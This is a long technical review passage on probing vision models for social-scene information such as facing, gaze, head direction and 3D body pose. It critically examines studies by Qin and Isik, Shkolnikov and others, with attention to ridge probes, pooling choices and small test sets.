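The language models had a large advantage because a person had watched each clip and described it in words. These people were asked to describe "the actions and interactions of the people in the video", and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the social ratings. The language models' scores therefore show that a sentence or two contains much of the information needed to predict the ratings, in a form that ridge regression can use, but not that language models understand social scenes better than vision models do.

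Garcia and colleagues altered the captions to find out which words mattered. Shuffling the words made no significant difference to predictions of six of the eight ratings. Masking the nouns worsened most predictions, but not those of facing or communication, which worsened when the verbs were masked.

As in the earlier example of the dinner table, a probe can predict facing from things that usually go with it. RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reached 0.64 on facing from captions alone, slightly more than DeiT3-L reached from the images. Some captions may have mentioned that the people faced each other, but verbs like "talk" and "hug" would account for much of the score anyway. A vision model could therefore score around 0.6 on facing just by recognising the activity. CLIP's 0.78 is harder to explain this way, though CLIP could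 combine the activity with other cues.

### Predicting brain activity

When Garcia and colleagues used the same method to predict responses in the brain scans, the language models no longer had an advantage. They were not the best models in any region, and were significantly worse than vision models in early visual cortex and in two regions that respond to faces and places.

Vision models predicted responses in the face and place regions well, and the leading models reached correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 there, but only about 0.25 to 0.3 in the parts of the STS that respond to social interaction. These raw correlations are not directly comparable because brain recordings are noisier in some regions than in others. But Garcia and colleagues also measured how reliable each region's responses were, and concluded that even the best models fell short in the lateral regions, which include the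 STS.

Video models did clearly better than image models in several of these regions. In the area that responds to motion, the video model with the best overall average reached 0.44 and the best image model reached 0.25. Video models did not have this advantage on most of the ratings, but they did better on communication, pleasantness and emotional intensity.

Garcia and colleagues also predicted the brain responses from the hand-made features in McMahon and colleagues' study, which include human ratings and simple measures of image content and motion. This short list of features scored 0.26 in the posterior STS and 0.29 in the anterior STS, about as high as the best networks, even though the networks use thousands of features. These scores don't show how much facing contributed, because the list also includes communication, which predicted STS responses better than facing did.

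### Models that receive gaze directly

If vision models lack information about relations between people, a model given this information should better predict human ratings of social scenes. *Relational Information Predicts Human Behavior and Neural Responses to Complex Social Scenes* (Qin, Malik and Isik, 2025) tested this with three small recurrent networks, which process a video frame by frame and carry forward a summary of earlier frames.

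The first, SocialGNN, receives each frame as a graph. Its nodes are the people's faces and the objects they look at, with their appearance and position, and its edges record who is looking at whom or what. The second, RNN Edge, receives only the edges, as a list of 20 ones and zeros. The third, RNN Node, receives only the nodes and serves as a control. Qin and colleagues trained all three to tell social from non-social clips in a separate dataset, using about 740 clips at a time. RNN Edge was the most accurate, even though it had no information about what anything looked like, and SocialGNN was second.

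The researchers then applied the networks to McMahon and colleagues' clips, which they first had to label with heads, objects and gaze directions. They used ridge regression to predict the ratings from the six numbers in each network's final hidden layer. SocialGNN and RNN Edge, which both use gaze information, predicted ratings of facing and communication significantly better than RNN Node (p = 0.0002 in each case), and also better than DeiT3-L. SocialGNN beat RNN Edge on facing (p = 0.006). RNN Node predicted scene size and distance better than both, but they predicted activity in the right STS better than RNN Node did.

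The comparison with RNN Node is convincing because the networks were similar in size and training. It shows that gaze relations help predict how people rate facing and communication. The comparison with DeiT3-L is much weaker evidence about what vision models lack.

- Qin and colleagues describe DeiT3-L as the best vision model in Garcia and colleagues' study. But CLIP ViT-L/14 had a higher average there, and scored 0.78 on facing against DeiT3-L's 0.63. Beating DeiT3-L doesn't establish that the small networks would beat CLIP.
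- DeiT3-L had only the pixels, while the small networks had the researchers' labels of where everyone was looking. If two people are looking at each other, raters will probably say that they face each other, so the input was already close to the answer.
- Six numbers are far easier to fit on 200 clips than 4,732. DeiT3-L could represent gaze perfectly well and still lose, as in the earlier example of a variable hidden among thousands of other numbers.

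### Which variable might be missing

These experiments show that the vision models, probed in this way, predict several human judgements of social scenes poorly, but they don't identify the cause. The models may lack information about gaze, body direction or motion. Motion is a candidate because *Mid-level motion statistics as a model for social perception* reports that simple measures of motion predicted communication ratings less well than features describing how motions in different directions and at different speeds combine. Alternatively, the models may represent all three, but in a form that ridge regression can't extract from 200 clips.

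The two image models in the table did much better on facing than on acting jointly, communicating or emotional intensity. This doesn't fit well with the idea that body orientation is the main thing missing from vision models' representations. Facing is the rating most directly tied to orientation, so we would expect the models to do worst on it. Orientation could still be the main thing missing if the models predict facing from the activity or the setting, and this shortcut fails for subtler judgements. The ratings alone can't show whether this happens.

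To test whether a vision model's representation lacks a variable, researchers can measure that variable, add it to the representation and see whether predictions of human judgements improve. Qin and Isik did this with the 3D position and direction of bodies. This test is more direct than fine-tuning the model on human similarity judgements, which might improve its predictions but wouldn't by itself reveal which variable had been missing.

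## Testing whether 3D body position and orientation are the missing variables

Qin and Isik first predicted the human ratings from 3D positions and directions alone, then added these measurements to the representations of the 351 vision models. They conclude that explicit representations of 3D pose are "largely absent" from current vision models. In a May 2026 conference abstract, they drop the word "largely" and hypothesize that the information is "absent from most AI vision models".

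### From a clip to twelve numbers

The measurements start with 4D Humans, the pose software that Goel, Pavlakos and colleagues (2023) describe in *Humans in 4D*. It finds each person in a frame and fits SMPL, an adjustable model of the human body, to them. In SMPL, 24 rotations set the pose and ten numbers set the build. These produce a mesh of 6,890 points, and each joint's position is a weighted sum of those points. On 3DPW, a common test set, Goel and colleagues' preferred version misplaces joints by 81 millimetres on average, not counting errors in the whole body's position.

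Depth is harder to estimate, because a small person nearby and a large person far away can look the same in an image from a single camera. 4D Humans was trained mainly on images of adults and places children too far back. Qin and Isik therefore replaced its depth estimate for each person with one from BEV, a network introduced in *Putting People in their Place* (2021). BEV combines the front view with an imaginary view from above, and was trained using people's ages.

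This gives three coordinates for each of 45 joints, or 270 numbers for two people. Qin and Isik averaged these over the 90 frames of each clip, then reduced them to 12 numbers, the 3D social pose features. Each person has a position and a direction, which take three numbers each. The position is the midpoint between the eyes. The direction is the average of two arrows, one from that midpoint to the nose and one from the neck to the nose, scaled to a length of 1.

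The position and orientation variables describe the head, so someone whose torso faces the camera but whose head is turned to a partner counts as facing the partner. The study therefore tests head direction more directly than body orientation, though the two usually match.

Qin and Isik dropped 26 clips for reasons such as one person hiding much of the other or standing partly outside the frame. They dropped the same clips for the vision models, which keeps the samples equal but limits the comparison to clips on which pose estimation worked. The failures that Goel and colleagues show include people in close physical interaction, so errors in the remaining clips may matter most for the rating of how much two people act jointly.

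### Predicting the ratings from pose alone

The table compares predictions of five ratings on the 47 test clips. Each number is a correlation minus the average correlation for the vision models alone. The column for the 12 features combines two differences that Qin and Isik report.

| Rating | 270 joint coordinates | 12 features | Vision model plus 12 features | Models that improved, of 351 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
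| Size of the scene | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.06 | 324 |
| Distance between people | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.08 | 304 |
| Facing each other | +0.25 | +0.27 | +0.29 | 349 |
| Communicating | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.15 | 322 |
| Acting jointly | +0.26 | +0.35 | +0.08 | 232 |

The joints predict every rating better than the average vision model does, and the 12 features do about as well as the full set. The facing scores that Qin and Isik list for individual models average about 0.44, which implies scores of about 0.69 for the joints and 0.71 for the 12 features. With 47 test clips, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.82. That is entirely above the models' average, so the joints' lead on facing is probably not just due to chance in the choice of test clips.

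Only the lead on facing was statistically significant (p = 0.0348), although the lead on acting jointly was slightly larger. The permutation test compares the joints' single score with the average of the other 351 scores, then repeats the comparison many times with the group labels shuffled. Each shuffle in effect picks one of the 352 scores at random, and p is the share of picks that lie at least as far from the average of the rest as the joints' score does. The lead on acting jointly was not significant because vision models' scores on it range from −0.32 to 0.58, which makes a score well above average less unusual than on facing.

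The p-value therefore describes how the joints rank among these models, not how the ranking would change with other clips. The usual correction for five ratings would require p to be below 0.01, and the lead on facing would miss that threshold.

Qin and Isik also tested a 2D version of the features, which left out the depth coordinate for both position and direction. It scored lower than the full joints by 0.55 on scene size, 0.32 on distance and 0.25 on communicating, but by only 0.06 on facing. They give no figure for acting jointly. The four losses average about 0.3, which Qin and Isik take as evidence that people rely on explicit 3D geometry.

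The individual losses fit that conclusion less well than the average does. The large loss on scene size makes sense, because people far from the camera are usually in large scenes. But most vision models already predict scene size with a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. The typical model predicts facing much less well than the joints do, yet flat positions and directions did almost as well on facing as 3D ones. The difference was 0.06, which is well within the noise for 47 clips. Depth therefore seems to be a small part of what the average model lacks when it predicts facing.

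### What remains after removing position or direction

To find out whether position and direction were both needed, Qin and Isik used a semi-partial correlation. Let J be the table of joint coordinates, with one row per clip, and let F hold the features to be removed, such as the six direction numbers. A ridge regression predicts J from F on the training clips, and the researchers keep what it fails to predict:

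E = J − FB

B holds the fitted weights, and E holds the residuals. A second ridge regression then tries to predict the ratings from E. If it can't, F already contained nearly all the information in the joints that ridge regression could use to predict the ratings. The correlation is called semi-partial because the researchers remove F from the predictors but leave the ratings unchanged.

| Rating | Head positions removed | Head directions removed | Both removed |
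|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Distance between people | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Facing each other | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Communicating | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Acting jointly | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

With both removed, almost nothing useful is left except for distance, so the 12 numbers summarise the joints well. Predictions of scene size and distance depend mostly on the head positions, as expected.

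The facing row is more surprising. After Qin and Isik removed the head directions, the remaining joint information still predicted the facing ratings with a correlation of 0.68, about the same as the full joints. When they removed the positions instead, the correlation was 0.75. Apparently, either the directions or the positions can be removed without making the predictions worse, as long as the other remains. This may be because people's arrangement in space is related to the way they face. For example, two people who stand close together at the same distance from the camera are often talking to each other.

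In their conference abstract, Qin and Isik call the features "both necessary and sufficient" to explain how well the joints predict the ratings. The evidence for sufficiency is good. By "necessary" they mean that neither positions nor directions alone account for everything the joints can predict. This is a much weaker claim than that a predictor needs both. For ratings of facing, the residuals suggest that a predictor could do without either one.

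The removal step may leave part of a variable behind, because ridge regression shrinks the weights in B. Suppose one joint coordinate were an exact copy of a direction number and the fit removed 95% of it. The remaining 5% would still be perfectly correlated with direction, and the second regression could scale it back up. The score of 0.08 after removing both sets suggests that the second regression recovered little in that case, but the fits may have used different penalties.

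If the leak was small, the facing ratings are a poor test of whether vision models lack direction in particular. A model that represented people's positions in a convenient form, but not which way they faced, could still have scored well.

### Adding the twelve numbers to a vision model

A vision model's representation has 4,732 numbers after compression. Qin and Isik scaled every column to the same variance, so 12 extra columns would make up only about 0.25% of the total. Ordinary ridge regression, which applies one penalty to all the weights, would give them little influence. Grouped ridge regression avoids this by using two penalties. It minimises

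||y − Hw − Fv||² + α_H||w||² + α_F||v||²

Here y is the column of ratings, H is the vision model's representation with weights w, and F is the table of 12 features with weights v. If α_F is small and α_H is large, the prediction relies mostly on the 12 features. Qin and Isik tried 200 random ways of dividing the weight between the two groups, each with a range of overall penalties.

Adding the features raised the average correlation on all five ratings (p < 0.001 for each). The gain was largest for facing, at 0.29, and 349 of the 351 models improved. This is good evidence that the 12 numbers are useful. Goel and colleagues similarly found that better 3D poses improved action recognition in video, which is a larger task.

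But a gain doesn't show that the information was missing from the representation. In the earlier example of a variable hidden among 4,732 equally strong numbers, a ridge probe trained on 177 clips reached an expected correlation of only 0.19. If a researcher adds a second copy of that variable as its own group, grouped ridge can give the copy a small penalty, and the correlation rises to nearly 1. The copy adds no new information, but it helps because the regression no longer has to find the variable among thousands of directions in the representation.

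The results for acting jointly suggest that this problem is real. The 12 features alone scored 0.35 above the average vision model. When Qin and Isik combined them with a vision model's representation, the average score was only 0.08 above it. So adding thousands of numbers to the 12 features lowered the score by about 0.27. The regression could have kept the higher score by giving every number from the vision model a weight of zero, but other weights must have fit the 177 training clips better.

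Some of that difference may be luck, because the score of the 12 features is a single result on 47 clips. But the regression did not make full use of the 12 numbers, even though they were in the input in the most convenient form possible and had their own penalty. The same content is much harder for the regression to use when a vision model encodes it across thousands of numbers.

The count of 349 out of 351 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Every model received the same 12 numbers and was tested on the same 47 clips, so if those numbers happened to suit those clips, nearly all the models would have improved together. The researchers also probably tested some networks more than once under different names. In Qin and Isik's list of results, four ResNeXt-101 networks of different widths have identical scores to four decimal places on all five ratings, and so do three ResNet-50 networks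 trained by different methods. Different networks would hardly ever produce such matches.

### Differences between the vision models

If models predict facing badly because they lack 3D pose, the models that encode pose best should do best on facing. Qin and Isik took the layer of each model that best predicted a rating and trained a probe to predict the 12 features from it. Across models, success at predicting the features correlated with success at predicting the rating:

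- 0.66 for facing
- 0.52 for communicating
- 0.39 for distance
- 0.32 for acting jointly
- 0.01 for scene size

With the 2D features, the correlation for facing fell to 0.45, and those for the other social ratings fell too.

The result for scene size counts against one alternative explanation, that some models are better at everything. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because the models differ less in how well they predict scene size, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect.

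A second explanation for the correlation of 0.66 is that some models recognise activities better than others. The facing ratings and the 12 features are closely related in these clips. A probe that can predict the facing rating from the activity, as in the caption experiments, could also use the activity to predict whatever part of head direction usually goes with it. Models that recognise activities better would then score higher on both tests, so we would expect a positive correlation whether or not pose information improves predictions of facing.

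Qin and Isik also point out that even the best models predicted the 12 features with a correlation of only about 0.5. That figure is imprecise because there were only 47 test clips, but even a modest correlation is hard to explain if the information is absent from those models. The figure may also understate what the models encode, because the researchers chose each layer for how well it predicted a rating, and another layer might have predicted pose better.

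The order of the two people could also lower this score. If one person stands on the left and the other on the right, and the software decides arbitrarily which of them is person 1, no representation of the clip could predict whether person 1 is on the left. Qin and Isik don't say how they ordered the two people. The success of the 12 features suggests that the order was at least partly consistent, because a linear probe in the earlier example could learn nothing about facing if the order was arbitrary.

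The scores of individual models make it harder to claim that vision models in general lack these variables. CLIP ViT-L/14 predicted facing about as well here (0.776) as it did for Garcia and colleagues, and the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32 reached 0.762. Both scored slightly higher than the 12 features (roughly 0.71), though with 47 clips the difference could easily be chance. Qin and Isik's claim covers only "most" models, so these results don't refute it, but they show that a standard vision model's representation can predict this judgement about as well as explicit pose does.

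Closely related networks can also get very different scores. DINO is a method for training image networks without labels. A DINO network that divides the image into patches 8 pixels wide scored 0.55 on facing, while one of the same size with 16-pixel patches scored 0.09. A smaller DINO network with 16-pixel patches scored 0.64. It is more likely that the networks arrange the information differently, or that the choice of layer and the fit to 177 clips went badly for one of them, than that only one of them discarded the directions people face.

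### The pose network that failed the same test

In Qin and Isik's test, even the best layer of the 4D Humans network itself predicted the ratings worse than the average vision model did. The network's design limits the conclusions we can draw from this result.

According to Goel and colleagues, the pose estimator, HMR 2.0, receives a crop of one person, resized to 256 × 192 pixels. A vision transformer with 50 layers turns the crop into 192 vectors of 1,280 numbers each. A second transformer, with six layers, combines these into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. A final linear step computes the pose, the build and the camera position as weighted sums of those 2,048 numbers. One of the 24 rotations in the pose is the global orientation, the direction of the whole body relative to the camera.

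The network's last step is therefore itself a linear probe for body orientation. It computes weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers, and a fixed formula converts these sums into a rotation. So the 2,048 numbers must contain the orientation that the network outputs. This step differs from Qin and Isik's probes mainly in its training. Goel and colleagues trained the network, including its last step, to predict pose, using a million training steps with 384 images each. Qin and Isik's probes were trained to predict a human rating from only 177 clips.

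The ratings could still be hard to predict from these layers for several reasons. HMR 2.0 processes each person separately, so none of its layers represents the two people together. The software links people across frames only afterwards. To get one representation per clip, Qin and Isik had to merge the activations for the two people, and they don't say how. Averaging them could have removed the facing information, as in the earlier pooling example, even if the network's layers contained it. The joint coordinates, by contrast, kept the two people separate.

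Cropping also removes information about position. Once the software has cut out and resized a person, the image no longer shows where in the frame that person was. HMR 2.0's layers may therefore lack the distance between two people, or the side on which the partner stands. If a probe fails to find those variables, they might really be absent. 4D Humans has a second network, which predicts how each person's pose will continue and also receives the person's 3D location. Qin and Isik tested this network's layers too, but like HMR 2.0, it handles one person at a time.

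The joints' depth information came from BEV rather than 4D Humans. This could explain part of the difference on scene size and distance, but it is unlikely to explain much of the difference on facing, where removing depth entirely lowered the score by only 0.06.

Qin and Isik instead suggest that the network's layers are suited to predicting the parameters of a body model, and don't represent joint positions "in a form suitable for linear decoding". The mathematics of SMPL supports this explanation, because each rotation except the global orientation is relative to a neighbouring part of the body. Calculating where the head points therefore requires multiplying the rotations of the whole body, the spine, the neck and the head. A linear probe can't do this, so head direction may be hard to read even from a layer that contains every rotation exactly.

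Qin and Isik's distinction between explicit and implicit information is therefore useful. Twelve numbers and 177 clips were enough to predict facing ratings well, and a system that represented those numbers explicitly would need few examples to learn a social judgement. Qin and Isik argue that building such numbers into vision models could help them learn from less data and make their reasoning easier to interpret. The 4D Humans result is consistent with that proposal.

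The result does count against the word "absent", because it works as an accidental positive control, a case in which researchers know that a variable is present and can check whether their method finds it. Body orientation is present in 4D Humans, and the method still scored 4D Humans below the average vision model. A low score therefore can't establish that another vision model lacks body orientation.

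## Probing for measured poses, head directions and gaze

When researchers measure a probe's target angle with several cameras or a depth sensor, the labels don't depend on what raters noticed, and the datasets can be much larger. In the earlier example, 177 clips were too few to find a variable hidden among 4,732 equally strong numbers. With 6,400 images and 1,024 numbers per image, ordinary least squares would recover such a variable exactly. Larger test sets also make the scores more precise. On 1,600 independent test images, a true correlation of 0.5 would nearly always produce a measured correlation between 0.46 and 0.54.

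*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), an early example of this approach for vision models, found that most of the models it tested encode the depth and tilt of visible surfaces. Models trained on images with text were the exception. Later work has probed for quantities that describe a person, such as the bend of a finger or the direction of a head.

### Hand joints in fourteen models

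The broadest of these studies is a single-author preprint from March 2026, in which Shkolnikov tested fourteen models, including encoders (networks that turn an image into a representation) and vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. His main dataset has 8,000 photographs of hands, with 6,400 for training and 1,600 for testing. There are five targets, one per finger, each the average bend of that finger's three joints. He also used 15,678 images of 20 people's heads, 900 video frames of household objects and 45,000 face images labelled with gaze direction. He reports head and gaze results for only a few models.

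Shkolnikov averaged each layer's values over all image patches and fitted a reduced-rank ridge regression. Ordinary ridge regression first gives a table of weights W with one row per target. A singular value decomposition then splits W into a sum of simple patterns, and the method keeps only the r strongest. The hand probe has five targets and so at most five patterns, which means that of the values he tried for r (3, 4, 5, 6 and 8), only 3 and 4 simplify it.

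SigLIP 2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT reached almost the same R², between 0.547 and 0.559, and an equivalence test supports treating them as tied. Shkolnikov had chosen the layers and settings on the test images, which inflates scores, so he checked the results with nested cross-validation. This method sets aside a tenth of the data for scoring, makes every choice on the other nine tenths, and repeats until each tenth has been the test set. These five encoders' scores changed by at most 0.006, while DINOv2's fell from 0.523 to 0.494. Probes trained on shuffled labels, random numbers or raw pixels all had an R² far below zero.

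The best probes had an average error of about 6.1°. If the angles are roughly normally distributed, always guessing each finger's mean angle would give an average error of about 9° to 11°, so the probes extracted a moderate amount of information. The thumb lowers the average R² considerably. Its angles have a standard deviation of only 4.9°, against 13° to 16° for the other fingers, and no model had an R² above 0.195 on it. SigLIP 2's average R² over the other four fingers is 0.65.

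CLIP and the two SigLIP models were trained on images with text, so the exception that the 2024 study found for depth and surface tilt doesn't extend to hand joints. Image classifiers did worse, with a score of 0.379 for DeiT3-L, the type of network that Qin and colleagues used as their comparison for social ratings. Shkolnikov attributes the gap mainly to the training objective, but this DeiT3-L was trained only on ImageNet-1K, which is much smaller than the leading encoders' training datasets. He also found that training another classifier on more images raised its score from 0.405 to 0.455.

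### How averaging hid the tilt of a head

The head-pose probe predicts yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nodding) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder). Shkolnikov trained it on 16 people and tested it on four others. The table gives R² with the patches averaged and, for DINOv2, also with attention pooling instead.

| Model | Pooling | Yaw | Pitch | Roll | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Averaging | 0.385 | 0.902 | 0.078 | 0.455 |
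| DINOv3 | Averaging | 0.705 | 0.948 | 0.168 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 | Averaging | 0.668 | 0.874 | 0.052 | 0.532 |
| DINOv2 | Attention | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.779 | 0.892 |

Head roll was decodable from the frozen DINOv2 network once attention pooling let the probe choose which patches to use, although a researcher who had seen only the averaged results could easily have reported that DINOv2 discards it. Attention pooling also raised the average for DINOv3 to 0.838 and for SigLIP 2 to 0.787.

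In its simplest form, attention pooling replaces the plain average of the patch vectors h₁, …, h_T with a weighted one:

Σ aₜhₜ, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₛ)

The probe learns the vector q and gives large weights to patches that resemble it, so if q matches the appearance of a face, the background gets almost no weight.

A small example shows how much the background can matter. Suppose an image has 256 patches with one number each. The head covers 12 patches, and all 12 hold the roll angle, scaled to a variance of 1. The other 244 hold unrelated values, also with a variance of 1. A linear probe on the average then reaches

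R² = 12² / (12² + 244) ≈ 0.37

Putting all the weight on the 12 head patches would give an R² of 1. If the head filled half the image, the plain average would reach 0.99, which is why averaging lowers R² less in a tight crop.

Shkolnikov's other datasets fit this explanation. Attention pooling raised DINOv3's score on individual hand joints only from 0.458 to 0.510, and it didn't help on tightly cropped objects. Attention pooling is not linear, so the head-pose gain might have come from a more flexible probe. If that were the main cause, we would expect similar gains on hands and objects.

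His patch-removal test is weaker evidence because removing random patches had almost as large an effect. Removing the 100 patches with the largest activations from the head images lowered R² by 0.126, and removing 100 random patches lowered it by 0.107.

Shkolnikov also chose when to stop training the attention probes based on their scores on the test set, which had only four people. The 0.892 is therefore too high, perhaps by a lot. But the choice of stopping point seems unlikely to have raised roll from 0.05 to 0.78.

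Other studies also suggest that averaging features hurts probing when the variable occupies a small part of the image. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), linear probes recovered a nearby bicycle's orientation well from activations pooled over its region of the image. By contrast, *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) decoded the slant of a textured surface from fully averaged features, with an R² of 0.83 for physical slant and 0.99 for slant relative to the line of sight. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed averaged features of 14 encoders and interpreted scores near those for shuffled labels as limited recovery, "not necessarily absent information".

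Qin and Isik's clips show wide scenes in which a head may cover very few patches. Their random projection mixes the head's activations with those from the rest of the picture, although it doesn't average the patches.

### The probe, the text answer and fine-tuning

Shkolnikov also asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, to state the finger angles in words. Its average error was 39.3° with a direct question, 20.0° when the prompt included three examples, and 139.3° when it was asked to reason step by step. He compares the 20.0° with the best probe's 6.1° and calls this a 3.3-fold gap within "the same model", but the 6.1° comes from a probe on SigLIP 2, a different model. The best probe on Qwen had an error of 7.3°, so the gap within Qwen is 2.7-fold.

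Part of that gap may come from Qwen's unfamiliarity with the dataset's conventions. The probe had 6,400 examples of how this dataset defines and scales a finger's bend, while Qwen had at most three. Qwen's error of 20° is about twice that of always guessing the average, so its numbers were on the wrong scale whether or not it could tell a bent finger from a straight one. MediaPipe Hands, which was built to track hands, also had an error of 16.3° on this test, with an R² of −2.44, so a large error here does not show that a model lacks information about hand pose.

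Shkolnikov then fine-tuned Qwen and another vision-language model, Gemma 3, on 2,000 labelled images. He used LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights while leaving the originals unchanged. Gemma's text answers were then off by 6.51°, compared with 6.59° for the probe on its frozen layers, and Qwen's were off by 7.45°. R² recovered only partially, reaching 0.400 for Gemma's text answers, compared with 0.505 for its probe, and 0.299 for Qwen's, compared with 0.435, because a few text answers had very large errors.

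He concludes that the models encode the geometry but never learned to express it in text. The layer-by-layer probes support this, but they also show that LoRA changed how much of the information was easy to read from the last layer, as well as teaching the model to report what was already there. In the frozen Gemma, R² fell from 0.505 at the start of the language network to 0.181 at its last layer. After fine-tuning, the last layer reached 0.283.

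### Where people are looking

On the gaze dataset, Shkolnikov's probe on DINOv3 had an average error of 3.1° and an R² of 0.855 for horizontal direction and 0.719 for vertical. CLIP's R² was almost the same for horizontal direction, at 0.854, but only 0.259 for vertical. These probes used averaged patches, so the low vertical scores may have the same cause as the low scores for roll. The high scores may overstate how well the models represent gaze, because he split the images at random, so the same 15 people appear in training and testing, and because a probe can predict much of a person's gaze direction from their head direction.

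A harder task is to find the object or place that a person in a photograph is looking at. In *Gaze-LLE*, Ryan, Bati and colleagues (2024) trained a small decoder for this on frozen DINOv2 features. The decoder acts as a probe here, though it has about 2.8 million weights. They first replaced the image networks in three existing gaze systems with frozen DINOv2. The average distance between the predicted and labelled targets rose in all three, in one system from 0.137 to 0.191 of the image's size. Taken alone, this would suggest that DINOv2 encodes gaze poorly.

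Ryan and colleagues then compared two decoders with the same number of weights, so the size of the probe can't explain the difference in their errors. A stack of convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring patches at each step, had an average error of 0.184. A decoder with a transformer layer, which can combine patches from anywhere in the image, had an error of 0.114. Adding a separate close-up of the head lowered the convolutional decoder's error to 0.155 but hardly changed the transformer decoder's, at 0.113. They conclude that DINOv2 already captures gaze direction from the full scene, and that the decoder has to relate distant parts of the picture to use it. The final version with a larger DINOv2 had an error of 0.099, close to the 0.096 of a single human annotator.

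Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PAGE*, dispute the conclusion that the scene is enough. They point out that Ryan and colleagues had combined the two sets of features position by position, so the top left of the close-up was paired with the top left of the whole scene. Ye and colleagues instead added the close-up's patches to the sequence, keeping DINOv3 frozen. The average error fell from 0.104 to 0.100 on the same benchmark, and by about 10% on two video benchmarks.

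Both groups could be largely right. The scene features clearly contain enough to find most targets. But the encoder receives a shrunken photograph, where the eyes may be only a few pixels wide. If shrinking erased the direction of the eyes, this would be one of the few cases of strict absence, because no decoder could recover that direction from the scene features. A close-up from the original photograph would then supply new information.

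The labels in the main benchmark are also less objective than a measured angle, because annotators guessed from each photograph what the person was looking at. For the GOO-Real dataset, researchers instead told people which object to look at. A version of Gaze-LLE not trained on GOO-Real had an average error of 0.174 on it, compared with 0.104 on the main benchmark. Ryan and colleagues attribute the higher error to the difference in labels and to the unusual retail setting, where people rarely face the camera.

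*GazeFlow* (2026) used ridge probes to predict where the wearer of a head-mounted camera is looking. The video model V-JEPA 2 scored slightly higher than the best layer of a vision-language model (0.378 against 0.370, where 1 is perfect). The camera never shows the wearer's eyes, so this tests whether a model encodes what attracts attention, not whether it can tell where a person in the video is looking.

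### Directions that carry over to new objects

A useful representation of direction should work for objects the probe wasn't trained on. *Orientation Bias and Abstraction in Working Memory* (Bauer, Yizhar and Spitzer, 2025) tested this by showing eight vision models rotated pictures of real objects, such as the hand of a clock. These objects cover the full 360° of orientation, whereas the striped patterns used in many earlier experiments cover only 180° because they look the same after half a turn.

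The study used representational similarity analysis, which involves no trained probe. This method measures how different a model's representations are for every pair of pictures, then compares these differences with the pattern expected if the model encoded orientation. For pictures of the same object, early and middle layers treated upright and inverted views as alike (a 180° pattern). Only the deepest layers showed a 360° pattern, which distinguishes the two views, and it was weak. Between different objects, the 180° pattern was weaker but still significant, and no layer showed a significant 360° pattern. The 40 people in the study reproduced orientations over the full 360°, and this ability carried over between objects.

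Bauer and colleagues conclude that the models lack an abstract representation of orientation. Their method supports a narrower conclusion, because it gives every part of the representation a fixed weight. If orientation accounts for 1% of the variation, it also accounts for about 1% of the squared differences between pictures and will hardly show up, even if a linear probe could read it perfectly. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between feature similarity and probe results. DINOv2 and V-JEPA gave similar features to the same point seen from different views, yet did poorly on 3D probes. Shallow probes could recover the 3D structure well from other models, even though those models gave the same point different features in different views.

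Trained probes can instead look too successful. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, rotated a picture, or an object within it, in steps of 1°. They kept all the patches separate and trained two ridge regressions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. The average error was below 3° for every picture and encoder, but two of the vision-language models that use these encoders answered "90°" to most questions about the rotation of one picture.

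But each probe was trained and tested on rotations of a single picture. A random fifth of the angles formed the test set, so a picture turned by 37° nearly always had a neighbour at 36° or 38° in the training set. A method that copied the angle of the most similar training picture could be wrong by only about 1°. The experiment therefore shows that rotation changes the representation smoothly, but it doesn't show that the encoder has a general code for orientation. When Gopinath and colleagues also rotated the background, the estimates of the object's angle became nearly random.

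Ding (2026) designed a stricter test in *Beyond the Training Cameras*. A simulated camera moves around a red and a blue ball while both stay centred on the same pixels, and a linear probe reads the viewing direction from a model's representation of a single image. In new scenes filmed from familiar camera positions, probes on all eight models were wrong by less than 7°, as was a small network that received only measurements of the balls' outlines and shadows. At camera positions far from those in the training set, that network's error rose to 63°, while the probes on seven of the eight models stayed between 6° and 8°. Those seven models must encode more about the viewing direction, in a form a linear probe can read, than the outlines and shadows provide.

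This didn't carry over when scanned household items replaced the balls. Ding found no code for direction that was shared across scenes in any model. Probes fitted to a single pair of objects were still accurate to within a few degrees near their training cameras, but a probe trained on one pair could not be relied on for another. Pooling mattered here too. Averaging over squares 24 pixels wide instead of 8 reduced the errors of DINOv2 and CLIP far from the training cameras by about 20°.

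Probes may work better on people than the results for household objects suggest. A kettle and a shoe have little in common that would mark their front, whereas all heads have a similar shape. Shkolnikov's head probes worked on four people who were not in their training data.

### From one head to two bodies

Published tests that read whole-body direction or pedestrian heading from a frozen general-purpose encoder seem to be rare. The nearest recent evidence concerns the positions of joints in the image. Wei, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Human-JEPA*, trained identical probes to find joints in photographs and measured average precision, which is 1 if the probe finds every joint closely enough without false detections. The score was 0.614 for the video model V-JEPA 2.1, 0.591 for Sapiens2 (a larger model trained on images of people) and 0.564 for DINOv3.

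Joint positions largely determine which way a body faces. If θ is the body's angle, with 0° facing the camera, and W is the width of the shoulders in the picture when they are square to it, then

x(left shoulder) − x(right shoulder) ≈ W cos θ

Here x increases towards the right of the picture, so the difference is positive for someone facing the camera and negative for someone facing away. The position of the nose relative to the shoulders shows which side the person is turned to, as long as the head and body point the same way. Wei and colleagues didn't test orientation itself, but since probes can locate joints fairly well in these models, it would be surprising if the models didn't represent body orientation at all.

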